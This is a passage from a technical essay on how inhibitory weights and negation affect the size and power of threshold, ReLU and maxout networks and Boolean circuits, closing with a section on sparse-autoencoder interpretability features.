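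On inputs of 0 and 1, the maximum is OR, which these networks cannot compute exactly. The rule about slopes also shows how far off they must be:

N(1,1) − N(0,1) ≥ N(1,0) − N(0,0)

If N is within ε of OR on all four inputs, the left side is at most 2ε and the right side is at least 1 − 2ε, so ε is at least 1/4. The plain sum ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ already achieves a maximum error of 1/4. With one inhibitory weight inside a ReLU, x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals the maximum of x₁ and x₂, which is exactly OR on these inputs.

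### Two inhibitory steps in a row

Inhibition can supply these missing functions even in a network that stays monotone. Take a neuron that is active by default, let the inputs inhibit it, and let it inhibit the output:

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

With both inputs off, the neuron's activity is 1 and the output is 0. One active input silences the neuron, which raises the output to 1. A second active input changes nothing, because the neuron is already silent. The formula therefore computes OR. Each input excites the output by inhibiting the neuron that inhibits it.

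Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) prove a general version of this in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. Two consecutive layers with non-positive weights and an activation function σ(z) between them can be replaced by two layers with non-negative weights and the activation −σ(−z), without changing the function they compute. The replacement works by moving the minus signs from the weights into the activation.

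For ReLU, the new activation is min(z, 0), which rises until it reaches 0 and then stays flat. ReLU is flat on the left and rises on the right, so the two bend in opposite directions. Combining them gives a ramp:

ReLU(min(αz − ½, 0) + 1)

This ramp is 0 when αz is below −½, 1 when αz is above ½, and linear in between. When α is large, the ramp is almost vertical between the two levels, so it approximates a threshold gate. Sartor and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with four layers of non-positive weights, counting the output layer, can approximate any monotone function. A network with only inhibitory weights can therefore approximate monotone functions that no ReLU network with only excitatory weights can.

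They also built a practical version, in which the sign of each weight determines which way its activation bends. They tested it on five data sets where the prediction had to rise or fall with certain inputs. On car fuel economy, its mean squared error was 7.34, against 10.31 for sigmoid neurons with non-negative weights. On predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the two were almost equal, at 69.5% and 69.3% accuracy. The convexity argument does not limit sigmoid neurons, because they level off at both ends.

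### What threshold neurons can do with positive weights

Threshold gates also level off at both ends. Networks of these gates with non-negative weights can approximate every continuous monotone function, but one hidden layer is not enough. Mikulincer and Reichman show this with a data set of three points, where the target output is 0 at (2,0) and (0,2), and 1 at (1,1). None of these points is at least as large as another in both coordinates, so the labels are consistent with a monotone function.

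Take a hidden neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ that is active at (1,1), which means that w₁ + w₂ reaches its threshold. If w₁ is at least as large as w₂, then 2w₁ also reaches the threshold, so the neuron is active at (2,0). Otherwise 2w₂ reaches it, and the neuron is active at (0,2). Everything that contributes to the output at (1,1) therefore contributes equally at one of the other two points:

N(2,0) + N(0,2) ≥ N(1,1) = 1

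At least one of the two outputs on the left is then ½ or more, although both should be 0.

This proof assumes that the output has no bias. Mikulincer and Reichman call the general case straightforward, but a bias of −1 makes it possible to fit the three points. One hidden neuron tests whether x₁ is at least 1, another tests whether x₂ is at least 1, and the output is their sum minus 1. A fourth point, (0,0) with label 0, repairs the argument. Any neuron that is active at (0,0) is active at all four points, so the inequality becomes

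N(2,0) + N(0,2) ≥ N(1,1) + N(0,0)

This holds for every bias, and fitting the labels would require 0 ≥ 1. With inhibitory weights, one hidden layer of threshold neurons can fit any data set.

A network without inhibitory weights can fit every monotone data set with three hidden layers. Mikulincer and Reichman count the output as a layer, so they call this a depth-4 network. Suppose there are n data points with d coordinates each, numbered in increasing order of their non-negative labels. The first hidden layer has dn neurons, one for each coordinate of each data point. Each neuron tests whether the input is at least as large as the data point in that coordinate. The second layer has n neurons. Neuron i is the AND of the d tests for point i, so it is active when the input is at least as large as point i in every coordinate. The third layer also has n neurons, and its neuron i is the OR of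 second-layer neurons i to n. The output is a weighted sum of the third layer, in which neuron i's weight is the difference between label i and the label before it. The hidden layers have dn + 2n neurons in total.

For example, let (1,3) have label 2, (3,1) have label 5, and (4,4) have label 6. On the input (3,1), only the second neuron of the second layer is active. It switches on the first two neurons of the third layer, whose output weights are 2 and 3, so the network correctly outputs 5. Without the third layer, the output would be 3, because (3,1) is smaller than (1,3) in the second coordinate.

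Fitting data this way can take many more neurons than an unrestricted network needs. Suppose each of n data points is larger than the one before and has a different label. Once a first-layer neuron switches on, it stays on for all larger points, so each step must switch on at least one new neuron, and the first layer needs at least n − 1 neurons. Unrestricted threshold networks with more layers can fit n well-separated points with on the order of √n neurons.

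### An exponential gap for threshold networks

Some functions require exponentially more neurons without inhibitory weights. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function h of d numbers between 0 and 1. Any monotone threshold network that approximates h with an error below ½ everywhere needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some fixed α above 0. With inhibitory weights, a number of neurons polynomial in d is enough to approximate h within any fixed margin of error.

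They start from Tardos's function, which takes the edges of a graph as bits, and replace each bit with a probability. Their function h(x) averages Tardos's function over random graphs in which each edge i is present independently with probability xᵢ. Raising a probability can only add edges, so h is monotone. If every probability is 0 or 1, the graph is no longer random and h equals Tardos's function.

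The proof of the lower bound turns the monotone network into a monotone circuit. It restricts the network's inputs to bits and rounds the output to the nearest whole number. Tardos's function has whole-number values, so rounding removes any error below ½. Each neuron is then a threshold gate with non-negative weights. Amos Beimel and Enav Weinreb had shown that AND and OR gates can replace such a gate, and that the number needed is polynomial in the number of its inputs, however large the weights are. Summing with positive weights can therefore save many gates, but never exponentially many. A small monotone network would give a small monotone circuit for Tardos's function, and no such circuit exists.

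For the upper bound, they build a network that estimates the average by sampling. It keeps the leading binary digits of each probability, uses random bits to draw polynomially many graphs, and computes Tardos's function on each with a small circuit that includes NOT gates. A network has no source of randomness, so its designer must fix the random bits in advance. For any single input, randomly chosen bits are very unlikely to give a poor estimate. Keeping only the leading digits leaves finitely many inputs, and with enough samples their failure probabilities add up to less than 1. So at least one choice of bits works for all of them, and the designer can build it in.

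Perfect matching could replace Tardos's function in this argument, and the 2025 matching theorem shows that it also gives an exponential gap. Both halves of the result concern the largest error over all inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether a similar gap exists for the average squared error, which is closer to what training usually minimises.

### Sigmoids and other activation functions

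The proof depends on each neuron outputting a single bit. A ReLU or sigmoid neuron outputs a real number, which can carry much more information. For inputs of 0 and 1, an older theorem about monotone real circuits already covers sigmoid networks, although Mikulincer and Reichman thought these would require new ideas.

*Proofs, Circuits, and Communication* (de Rezende, Göös and Robere, 2022) traces these circuits to Pavel Pudlák's work in 1997. The inputs and the final output are bits, but the signals in between can be any real numbers. Each gate can compute any function of two signals that never decreases when either signal rises.

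A monotone network is easy to rewrite as a monotone real circuit. A neuron with m inputs becomes m − 1 gates that add up the weighted inputs two at a time, and the last gate also applies the bias and the activation function. Each gate is non-decreasing as long as the activation is. One more gate turns the network's output into a bit by comparing it with a cut-off. A lower bound for monotone real circuits therefore applies to monotone networks with any non-decreasing activation, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh.

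Pudlák proved an exponential lower bound for distinguishing the two kinds of graph in Tardos's argument, those with a large clique and those whose vertices fall into too few groups to contain one. Since Tardos's function distinguishes these two kinds, any monotone network that approximates it with error less than ½ must be exponentially large. Armin Haken and Stephen Cook proved another exponential lower bound for a graph problem called the broken mosquito screen.

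ReLU networks with inhibition can compute the same function with polynomially many neurons. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, build a threshold gate from two ReLU neurons:

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

For integers z, this is 1 when z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can therefore simulate any threshold circuit by using about twice as many neurons and one extra inhibitory weight per gate.

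The bound also covers the pairs of inhibitory layers that Sartor and colleagues studied. These pairs are equivalent to layers with non-negative weights and a different non-decreasing activation, so the network is still a monotone real circuit. The pairs make it possible to approximate every monotone function, but they do not let a small network compute Tardos's function. The same substitution can remove all the inhibitory weights from a network if each input either raises the output along every path or lowers it along every path. Inhibitory weights can therefore make a network exponentially smaller only if some input raises the output along one path and lowers it along another.

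Monotone real circuits are much stronger than ordinary networks. The earlier counting argument relied on slice functions, which output 0 when fewer than k inputs are active, 1 when more than k are active, and can output either when exactly k are active. Most slice functions need exponentially many Boolean gates, even with NOT. Arnold Rosenbloom showed, however, that monotone real circuits can compute all of them with a number of gates proportional to n.

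Two sums are enough to show why. Let s be the number of active bits in the input, let c be the number that the input spells out in binary, and let M be larger than 2ⁿ. The circuit computes Ms + c and Ms − c. Each bit's weight is M plus or minus a power of two no larger than 2ⁿ⁻¹, so all the weights are positive. Among inputs with exactly k active bits, a larger c raises the first sum and lowers the second, so no input is at least as large as another in both. The last gate can therefore give each of these inputs any output and still be monotone. This gate works as an enormous look-up table, which no ordinary neuron could replace. Pudlák's bound holds even for circuits with gates like this, so it does not depend on the details of the activation function.

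### Networks that compute real numbers

All the exponential gaps so far are for Boolean functions. *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) proves one for a function with real inputs and a real output. The proof uses maxout neurons, which output the largest of several weighted sums. ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot compute the larger of two numbers, so using them would make the comparison too easy. Maxout networks with non-negative weights can compute every convex monotone function with finitely many linear pieces.

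Their function finds the best directed spanning tree. Suppose a company has n offices, and every office except headquarters must forward its mail to one other office, so that all mail eventually reaches headquarters. Each possible link has a value, and the function returns the highest total value of any arrangement that works. For two branches, A and B, and headquarters H, it is

max(AH + BH, AB + BH, BA + AH)

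where AB is the value of the link from A to B. Choosing the best link for each office separately can fail, because A and B may choose each other. For 20 offices, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ arrangements that work.

With negative weights, O(n³) neurons can compute this function exactly, but without them any maxout network needs 2^Ω(n) neurons. Hertrich and Stargalla build the smaller network from an earlier arithmetic circuit that adds, multiplies and divides. They replace addition with taking the maximum, multiplication with addition, and division with subtraction.

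The lower bound still holds if the network may use negative weights on its inputs but nowhere else. To stay small, the network therefore needs inhibition in its later layers, even if the negative of every input is available.

So far this is the only function for which they can prove such a gap. Computing the best assignment of workers to jobs also takes 2^Ω(n) neurons without negative weights, but nobody knows whether polynomially many are enough when negative weights are allowed. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, had already proved exponential lower bounds for several other optimisation problems, including finding the heaviest matching in a general graph. Their method measures how many inequalities are needed to describe a problem as a linear program. It does not extend to unrestricted networks, because these can use negative weights to subtract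 the solution of one linear program from that of another.

Inhibition can also reduce the number of layers a network needs. Bakaev and colleagues study a function that works like an account balance that can never fall below zero. It starts at 0, adds each change in turn, and replaces any negative result with 0. For example, changes of 5, −7 and 4 give balances of 5, 0 and 4. A monotone ReLU network needs n hidden layers to compute the balance after n changes.

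Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers with inhibitory weights can compute any function that a ReLU network of any depth can. But these layers may have to be enormous. A construction in *Two hidden layers suffice* (2026) computes the maximum of N numbers with 2^O(N log N) neurons in the second layer.

A few more layers avoid this problem. The final balance is the largest of n + 1 numbers: 0, the last change, the sum of the last two changes, and so on. Comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, takes about log₂ n layers and a number of comparisons proportional to n. For 1,000 changes, 10 hidden layers are enough, compared with 1,000 in a monotone ReLU network.

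### Small weights and few layers

The threshold gates in the results above could have positive weights of any size. Chen and colleagues studied circuits of counting gates, which give every input a weight of 1 and output 1 when enough inputs are on. A larger weight requires several parallel wires, so the number of wires, which they use to measure circuit size, is also the total weight.

Their function adds k numbers of N bits each and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2^N. One threshold gate with positive weights can compute it by weighting each bit by its place value. For 64-bit numbers, however, the largest weight is 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, times the smallest.

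Without inhibition, counting gates can't handle these place values in a small circuit. With two 4-bit numbers, for example, the total must reach 16. The numbers 1001 and 0110 contain four 1s but add up to only 15, while 1100 and 0100 contain three 1s and add up to 16. A gate that counts 1s therefore puts the two pairs in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues build their test inputs from longer versions of these pairs. In the pairs that reach the total, one randomly chosen column contains two 1s, every column to its left contains one 1, and every column to its right contains none. In the pairs that fall short by 1, every column contains exactly one 1. A single gate with small weights can barely do better than guessing on these inputs. For circuits with more layers, Chen and colleagues add more numbers and build harder inputs one layer at a time.

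For any constant depth d of at least 2, a monotone circuit of counting gates needs 2^Ω(N^(1/d)) wires to add d numbers. Chen and colleagues also construct circuits that match this bound up to the constant in the exponent.

A depth-2 circuit with inhibitory weights and polynomially many wires can replace any threshold gate. Mikael Goldmann, Johan Håstad and Alexander Razborov first proved that such circuits exist, and Goldmann and Marek Karpinski showed how to build them. Their circuits contained negative weights even when the original gate had none, and they asked whether a monotone circuit of constant depth could do the same efficiently. Thomas Hofmeister ruled this out for depth 2 by proving a lower bound of 2^Ω(√N) for adding two numbers, and Chen and colleagues ruled it out for every constant depth.

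Inhibition can thus replace large positive weights. A shallow network that must keep its weights small may need inhibition to imitate even a single neuron whose weights are all positive. More layers can remove this need, since polynomial-size monotone circuits of AND and OR gates can imitate any such neuron if their depth grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs. The constants in the lower bound are also so extreme that, at depth 2, its explicit version applies only to numbers with at least 2²⁶⁶ (about 10⁸⁰) bits.

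Large positive weights cannot always replace inhibition in a shallow network. Håstad and Goldmann studied a formula with d + 1 alternating layers of AND and OR gates, and proved that threshold circuits of depth d with non-negative weights of any size need 2^Ω(n^(1/(2d))) gates to compute it, where n is the number of inputs. With negative weights, threshold circuits of depth 3 can compute the same formula for every constant d, using a method due to Eric Allender and Andrew Yao. The size of these circuits grows faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the lower bound for circuits without inhibition.

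## The case that negation can be replaced cheaply

Some complexity theorists think negation matters less than the exponential gaps suggest. In *A Negative Comment on Negations*, Lipton and Regan (2021) write that "negations are not the critical issue", although many people came to see negation as the "final frontier" of circuit complexity. Their main evidence is that monotone circuits are almost as efficient as circuits with negation when every input has the same number of active bits. They also ask when, and to what extent, inhibitory links in neural networks are critical. Older results about complements and about circuits with only a few NOT gates support the same view.

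### Complements instead of inhibitory weights

A threshold gate can do without an inhibitory weight on x if it also receives the complement of x. For any weight w,

−wx = w(1 − x) − w

The right-hand side has a positive weight on the complement and a constant, which can move into the threshold. Take a gate that outputs 1 when

3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 1

Adding 4 to both sides gives the same condition with positive weights only:

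3a + 2b + 4(1 − c) ≥ 5

If c is an input of the circuit, its complement has to come with it. If c is the output of another gate, a second gate can compute the complement. The gate above, for instance, outputs 0 exactly when 3a + 2b − 4c is at most 0. Reversing the signs and applying the identity to a and b turns this into

3(1 − a) + 2(1 − b) + 4c ≥ 5

The complement of a threshold gate is therefore another threshold gate, and it too can have positive weights.

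Gupta and Zia (2001), in *Quantum Neural Networks*, call this a standard technique and apply it to whole circuits. They start at the output gate and replace each negative weight with a positive weight on a complement. Then they move down one layer, add the complements that the layer above now needs, and repeat until they reach the inputs. Each gate appears in at most two versions, so a circuit with S gates grows to at most 2S gates. Its depth and largest weight stay the same.

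One threshold circuit for XOR has a gate h1 that tests A + B ≥ 1, a gate h2 that tests A + B ≥ 2, and an output gate that tests h1 − h2 ≥ 1. To remove the negative weight on h2, the output gate can instead test h1 + (1 − h2) ≥ 2, where a gate that tests (1 − A) + (1 − B) ≥ 1 computes 1 − h2. The new circuit checks that at least one input is on and at least one is off. It still has three gates, because the gate for 1 − h2 replaces the gate for h2.

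ReLU neurons benefit as well. With non-negative weights they cannot compute OR from x₁ and x₂ alone, but they can if they also receive the complement of x₁:

x₁ + ReLU((1 − x₁) + x₂ − 1)

If x₁ is on, the ReLU is 0 and the total is 1. If x₁ is off, the total is x₂. ReLU neurons with non-negative weights can simulate any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, using three neurons per gate, if the network carries every signal together with its complement.

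None of this contradicts the exponential lower bounds, which apply to circuits that receive only the original n inputs. A circuit that also receives the complements is monotone in its 2n inputs, but switching on x also switches off 1 − x, so its output can fall. Perfect matching has a polynomial-size circuit with positive weights if each possible edge comes with a second bit that is on when the edge is missing. A circuit can produce these extra bits with one NOT gate per input. Any threshold circuit can therefore work with only n inhibitory weights, all directly on the inputs, if it roughly doubles in size.

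### A few NOT gates are enough

Even n NOT gates are far more than necessary. A. A. Markov showed in 1958 that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates, where the brackets mean rounding up, are enough to compute any function of n bits (cited in Morizumi, 2008, *A Note on the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions in Boolean Formulas*). That is 10 for 1,000 inputs and 20 for a million.

For three inputs, the bound is two NOT gates. Ando and Takefuji (2020), in *A Curious New Result of Resolution Strategies in Negation-Limited Inverters Problem*, describe this case as the "two-inverter puzzle". The task is to compute the complements of three bits with any number of AND and OR gates but only two NOT gates. One solution uses the NOT gates as follows:

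N1 = NOT (at least two inputs are on)

N2 = NOT (an odd number of inputs are on)

"At least two" is monotone. "An odd number" is not, but it can reuse N1: the number is odd if all three inputs are on, or if at least one is on and N1 is 1. The complement of x1 is then

NOT x1 = (N1 AND N2) OR (N1 AND (x2 OR x3)) OR (N2 AND x2 AND x3)

The table checks this formula for each possible number of active inputs.

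| Inputs on | N1 | N2 | The formula becomes | Why this equals NOT x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x1 is off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x2 OR x3 | x1 is off exactly when x2 or x3 is the active input |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | x2 AND x3 | x1 is off exactly when x2 and x3 are the active inputs |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 is on |

The formulas for x2 and x3 are the same with the inputs swapped.

N1 and N2 are the complements of the two binary digits of the number of active inputs. As that number rises from 0 to 3, their values go from 11 to 10, 01 and 00. Every circuit with few NOT gates counts down in a similar way, which is why Markov's bound is a logarithm. The outputs of the NOT gates, taken in circuit order, form a binary number whose leading digit comes from the first gate. As the inputs switch on one at a time, this number can never rise, because a NOT gate can switch on only if an earlier one switches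 off at the same moment. While the number stays the same, the rest of the circuit is monotone, so no output can fall. With r NOT gates, the number has at most 2ʳ values and can change at most 2ʳ − 1 times. In a circuit that complements n inputs, an output falls at each of the n steps, so the number must change n times and 2ʳ must be at least n + 1.

Markov also found the exact number of NOT gates that each single function needs. If d is the largest number of times the output can fall from 1 to 0 as inputs switch on one by one, the number is ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉. XOR of two bits falls once, so it needs one NOT gate. A function that tests whether an odd number of 1,000 bits are on falls 500 times, so it needs nine.

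Using so few NOT gates adds little to a circuit's size. In *The Complexity of Negation-Limited Networks*, Fischer proved that any circuit of C gates on n inputs has an equivalent with only ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates and at most 2C + O(n²(log n)²) gates in total. The 2C comes from carrying complements through the circuit, and the other term comes from complementing the inputs. In *Improved construction of negation-limited circuits*, Beals (1995) later reduced the number of gates needed to complement all n inputs to O(n log n), at depth O(log n).

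These reductions depend on using each NOT gate's output many times, but in a formula each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Morizumi proved that a formula needs d NOT gates, so the odd-number test on 1,000 bits needs 500 instead of nine. Miklos Santha and Christopher Wilson showed that circuits of constant depth can also need more than ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates.

Much less is known about circuits with fewer NOT gates than Markov's number. *Learning Circuits with Few Negations* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2015) cites a theorem by Kazuyuki Amano and Akira Maruoka that circuits for the clique function need superpolynomial size if they have fewer than (1/6) log log n NOT gates. The theorem covers circuits with even one NOT gate only when the graph has more than 2⁶⁴ vertices. Benjamin Rossman came much closer to Markov's number for circuits of logarithmic depth, with a monotone function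 that such circuits cannot compute with fewer than (½ − ε) log n NOT gates.

### Inputs with a fixed number of active bits

The NOT gates in the three-bit circuit only provide information about how many inputs are on. If that number is known in advance, the circuit does not need them. Suppose that exactly k inputs are on. If xᵢ is off, all k active inputs are among the others, but if xᵢ is on, only k − 1 of them are. Therefore

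NOT xᵢ = (at least k of the other inputs are on)

This is a single threshold gate whose weights are all 1. When exactly two of the three inputs are on, the gate computes the complement of x1 as x2 AND x3, as in the table.

The inputs with exactly k active bits form a slice. On a slice, these n gates can supply all the complements that the earlier construction needs. A threshold circuit with S gates therefore has an equivalent on that slice with positive weights and at most 2S + n gates.

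Berkowitz proved the corresponding result for AND and OR gates in 1982, for slice functions, whose outputs are fixed everywhere except on the slice. Austrin and Risse (2023) state in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* that a slice function with a circuit of C gates has a monotone circuit of at most 2C + O(n² log n) gates. Savage, in *Circuit Complexity IV*, gives 2C + O(n(log n)²). The monotone circuit also gives the correct output outside the slice. With fewer than k active inputs, all the substitutes for complements are 0, which can only lower the output, and the correct output is 0. With more than k, they are all 1, which can only raise the output, and the correct output is 1.

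Lipton and Regan apply this to factoring, which may require circuits of superpolynomial size. The n-bit numbers with exactly n/2 ones form a slice, so leaving out NOT gates makes the best circuit for factoring them at most about twice as large. Lipton and Regan conclude that if small circuits for factoring exist, negation cannot be what makes them possible. Their argument also works without the restriction to n/2 ones, because writing each bit next to its complement turns every n-bit number into a 2n-bit string with exactly n ones, as Fischer's survey shows.

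Results in cryptography partly support this case. Oded Goldreich and Rani Izsak used the middle slice to prove that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, then some of them have polynomial-size monotone circuits. But in *The Power of Negations in Cryptography*, Guo, Malkin and colleagues prove that a one-way function cannot be monotone if it is a permutation, meaning that it maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, need at least log₂ n − O(1) NOT gates, which is almost Markov's maximum.

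Slices also show why the known lower bounds do not settle how important negation is. Savage describes an NP-complete slice function based on finding a clique that contains half of a graph's vertices. Negation reduces the circuit size of this function by at most a factor of about two, so a superpolynomial lower bound on the size of its monotone circuits would prove that P and NP are different. The existing proofs cannot establish such a bound because, as Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues explain, the approximation method needs accepted inputs with few active bits and rejected inputs with many, but all inputs on a slice have the same number. Lipton and Regan call this obstacle the "Slice Gap".

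### Which restrictions make negation unnecessary

Slices are one case of a more general rule. If a function only has to be right on some set of inputs, it extends to a monotone function on all inputs exactly when switching bits on never turns an accepted input in that set into a rejected one.

If there is such a pair, no monotone function can fit both inputs. If there is none, the extension can accept exactly those inputs that are at least as large as some accepted input in the set. This extension is monotone and accepts all the inputs it should. It also rejects all the inputs it should, because no rejected input in the set lies above an accepted one.

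XOR fails the test because it accepts (1,0) and rejects (1,1). If (1,1) never occurs, OR can replace XOR. On a slice, no input lies below another, so every function passes.

Negation is also easy to replace in a group of bits where exactly one is on. With seven bits for the days of the week, "not Monday" is the OR of the other six. The word at a given position in a text can be represented in the same way, with one bit for each possible word.

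Passing the test guarantees that a monotone extension exists, but the extension may need a very large circuit. Perfect matching is monotone, so it passes the test on the set of all graphs, but its monotone circuits are exponentially large. Slices and groups with one active bit are special because a small monotone circuit can also replace each complement. In *Ceilings of Monotone Boolean Functions*, Dunne looks for other cases in which negation saves little. The paper characterises the pairs of monotone functions g and h for which (f AND g) OR h has closely related circuit sizes with and without NOT gates, for every monotone function f. The slice functions are the case where g is "at least k inputs are on" and h is "more than k inputs are on".

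### Moving all the inhibition into one subtraction

Slices are also useful when the number of active inputs is not known in advance. For any Boolean function f and any k from 0 to n, let fₖ be the slice function that agrees with f when exactly k inputs are on. On an input with m active bits, the functions f₀ to fₘ₋₁ are 1, fₘ equals f, and the rest are 0. Their sum is therefore m + f(x), which gives

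f(x) = (f₀ + f₁ + … + fₙ) − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

For XOR, both f₀ and f₁ are A OR B, and f₂ is always 0. The formula becomes 2(A OR B) − (A + B), which is 1 when one input is on and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

*Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries* (2023) shows that any function on n inputs with constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can be decomposed into 2n + 1 monotone functions that also have such circuits, for example its n + 1 slice functions and the n inputs themselves.

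If f has a threshold circuit with S gates, each slice function fₖ needs at most 2S + n + 3 gates with positive weights: 2S + n to compute f correctly on the slice, two to compare the number of active inputs with k, and one to combine the results. All the slice functions together need at most (n + 1)(2S + n + 3) gates. One ReLU neuron can count the active inputs, and a single weight of −1 can subtract that count from the sum of the slice functions. Any threshold circuit can therefore be converted into a network with one inhibitory weight, with only polynomial growth in size. Markov's theorem requires more than one NOT gate because a NOT gate outputs only one bit, whereas a ReLU neuron can output the whole count.

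This construction also explains how negation can be both exponentially powerful and almost entirely replaceable. Tardos's function has polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates, so it has a polynomial-size network with one inhibitory weight. Without that weight, the network must be exponentially large. The slice functions all have small circuits with positive weights, but combining them is difficult because a monotone network cannot subtract the count. Valiant's results on arithmetic circuits follow the same pattern.

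### How many inputs the negation must involve

The number of inhibitory weights is a poor measure of how much information passes through them. In the network above, the single inhibitory weight carries a count of all n inputs. *Lower Bounds for DeMorgan Circuits of Bounded Negation Width* (Jukna and Lingas, 2019) uses a different measure for circuits that compute monotone functions and have NOT gates only on the inputs.

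Expanding such a circuit turns it into an OR of ANDs. Every minimal set of inputs that turns the function on must then appear in one of the ANDs, possibly with some negated inputs but no other unnegated ones. The circuit has negation width w if each minimal set appears in an AND with at most w negated inputs. Monotone circuits have width 0. For example, (A AND NOT B) OR B computes A OR B, whose minimal sets are A alone and B alone. A appears only with NOT B, so the width is 1.

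Suppose the function has M minimal sets with at most m inputs each. Jukna and Lingas prove that a circuit of width w can be smaller than the best monotone circuit by a factor of at most about

8 · mʷ · log₂ M

Perfect matching with 20 workers has 20! minimal sets of 20 edges each. A width of 1 can therefore reduce the number of gates by a factor of at most about 9,800, and a width of 2 by at most about 195,000. For any fixed width, these factors grow only polynomially with the number of workers. An exponential reduction requires a width that grows with the number of inputs. For Tardos's function, circuits of width up to n^(1/7) still need 2^Ω(n^(1/7)) gates.

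The proof turns a circuit of width w into monotone circuits by guessing which inputs are off. When w is smaller than m, it selects each input with probability 1/m and sets the selected inputs to 0 and their complements to 1. It then sets all other complements to 0. The resulting circuit is monotone, and it never outputs 1 where the function is 0. It still recognises a given minimal set if the proof selected none of the set's m inputs but did select the w inputs whose complements appear with it. This happens with probability at least

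(1 − 1/m)ᵐ · (1/m)ʷ ≥ 1/(4mʷ)

About 8 · mʷ · log₂ M such circuits are enough to recognise every minimal set. Joining them with OR gates gives a monotone circuit for the whole function.

Although the width must grow, it can be much smaller than n. Jukna and Lingas divide n inputs into n^(1−ε) blocks of n^ε inputs, apply Tardos's function to each block, and join the results with OR. Each AND in the expansion needs complements from only one block, so the width is at most n^ε, and the circuit has polynomial size. For any fixed ε above 0, monotone circuits for the same function are exponentially large. The saving can also be modest, as in testing whether a graph on n vertices contains a triangle. This takes n^(3−o(1)) gates in a monotone circuit, and allowing a width of n^ε reduces the number to O(n^(3−ε/4)).

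Jukna and Lingas also explain how negation can make a circuit for a monotone function smaller. A circuit that is smaller than every monotone circuit for its function must produce contradictory ANDs, which contain both an input and its complement and so are always 0. If it produced none, replacing every complement with 1 would give a monotone circuit of the same size for the same function. Merely checking that some inputs are off therefore can't make the circuit smaller than the smallest monotone one. The circuit has to create terms that later cancel, as the determinant does in the matching algorithm.

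### Where the replacements stop working

The replacements that add little to a circuit's size need either the complements of the inputs or a guarantee about the inputs. A circuit that has to compute the complements itself needs at least a little negation.

The substitutes for complements are all correct only when exactly k inputs are active. If k + 1 are active, leaving out any one input still leaves at least k on, so every substitute is 1 and each active input appears to be both on and off. With k − 1 active inputs, every substitute is 0, and the circuit can't detect that any input is off.

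A few NOT gates are enough if the number of active input bits varies within a narrow range. Nearly all strings of n bits have a number of ones that differs from n/2 by at most a small multiple of √n. Blais and colleagues use this to show that a circuit with ½ log₂ n + O(1) NOT gates can compute any Boolean function correctly on 99% of its inputs. For a million input bits, this is about 10 gates plus a constant, compared with 20 for getting every input right. They also prove that almost every function needs about this many, so allowing some errors only halves the number.

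Complements are much less helpful when the signals are real numbers. The complement of a threshold gate is another threshold gate, which is why the construction could continue from layer to layer. Maxout neurons lack this property. The negative of max(a, b) is min(−a, −b), which isn't convex, so no network of maxout neurons with non-negative weights can compute it. Providing −a and −b as extra inputs therefore does not remove the need for inhibition in later layers, which fits Hertrich and Stargalla's lower bound for directed spanning trees.

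ReLU networks with non-negative weights have the same problem on real inputs. The complement 1 − x is a straight line, so a network that receives both x and 1 − x still computes only convex functions of x. The complement therefore does not help it approximate the square root.

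## The case for explaining models through positive, conjunctive features

Any one prompt involves very little of the information stored in a language model. For example, features for Danish geography can stay at zero when the question is about basketball. Many interpretability researchers therefore explain a model's output through the few features that are active. Each active feature marks something as present, and later features combine earlier ones.

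Ameisen and colleagues describe how an 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group excite features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and these excite a feature for writing "DAG". The largest dictionary for this model has 10 million features, but on average only 88 are active on each token, which is a word or part of a word. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, an average of 235 out of 30 million are active. Because fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active in both models, researchers can examine the active features without first guessing which ones matter.

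### Where positivity and sparsity come from

A sparse autoencoder computes feature activations z from a layer's activations h, and then uses them to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

h ≈ Dz + c

Training sets the matrices U and D and the biases b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Because ReLU keeps z at 0 or above, a feature can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. An activation of 0 then means the property is absent, and a larger activation means it is more strongly present. Two opposite properties, such as formal and informal language, normally need two features.

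Training also penalises activity, because ReLU alone does not make the features sparse. The original penalty was proportional to each activation. Shi and colleagues explain that this also shrinks the activations of useful features, because smaller values reduce the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues instead penalise the tanh of each activation, scaled by the size of the feature's output weights. The tanh levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. They also replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs 0 up to a learned threshold and passes larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 becomes 0, while 2.1 stays 2.1.

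These rules restrict the activations but not the weights. U and D can contain negative numbers, so features can still inhibit one another, and a sparse dictionary is not a monotone network.

The sparsity penalty used in training a dictionary also favours conjunctive features. If "red" and "triangle" often occur together, replacing two active features with a single "red triangle" feature can reduce the penalty. Some of the conjunctions that researchers find may therefore come from the dictionary's training rather than from the model.

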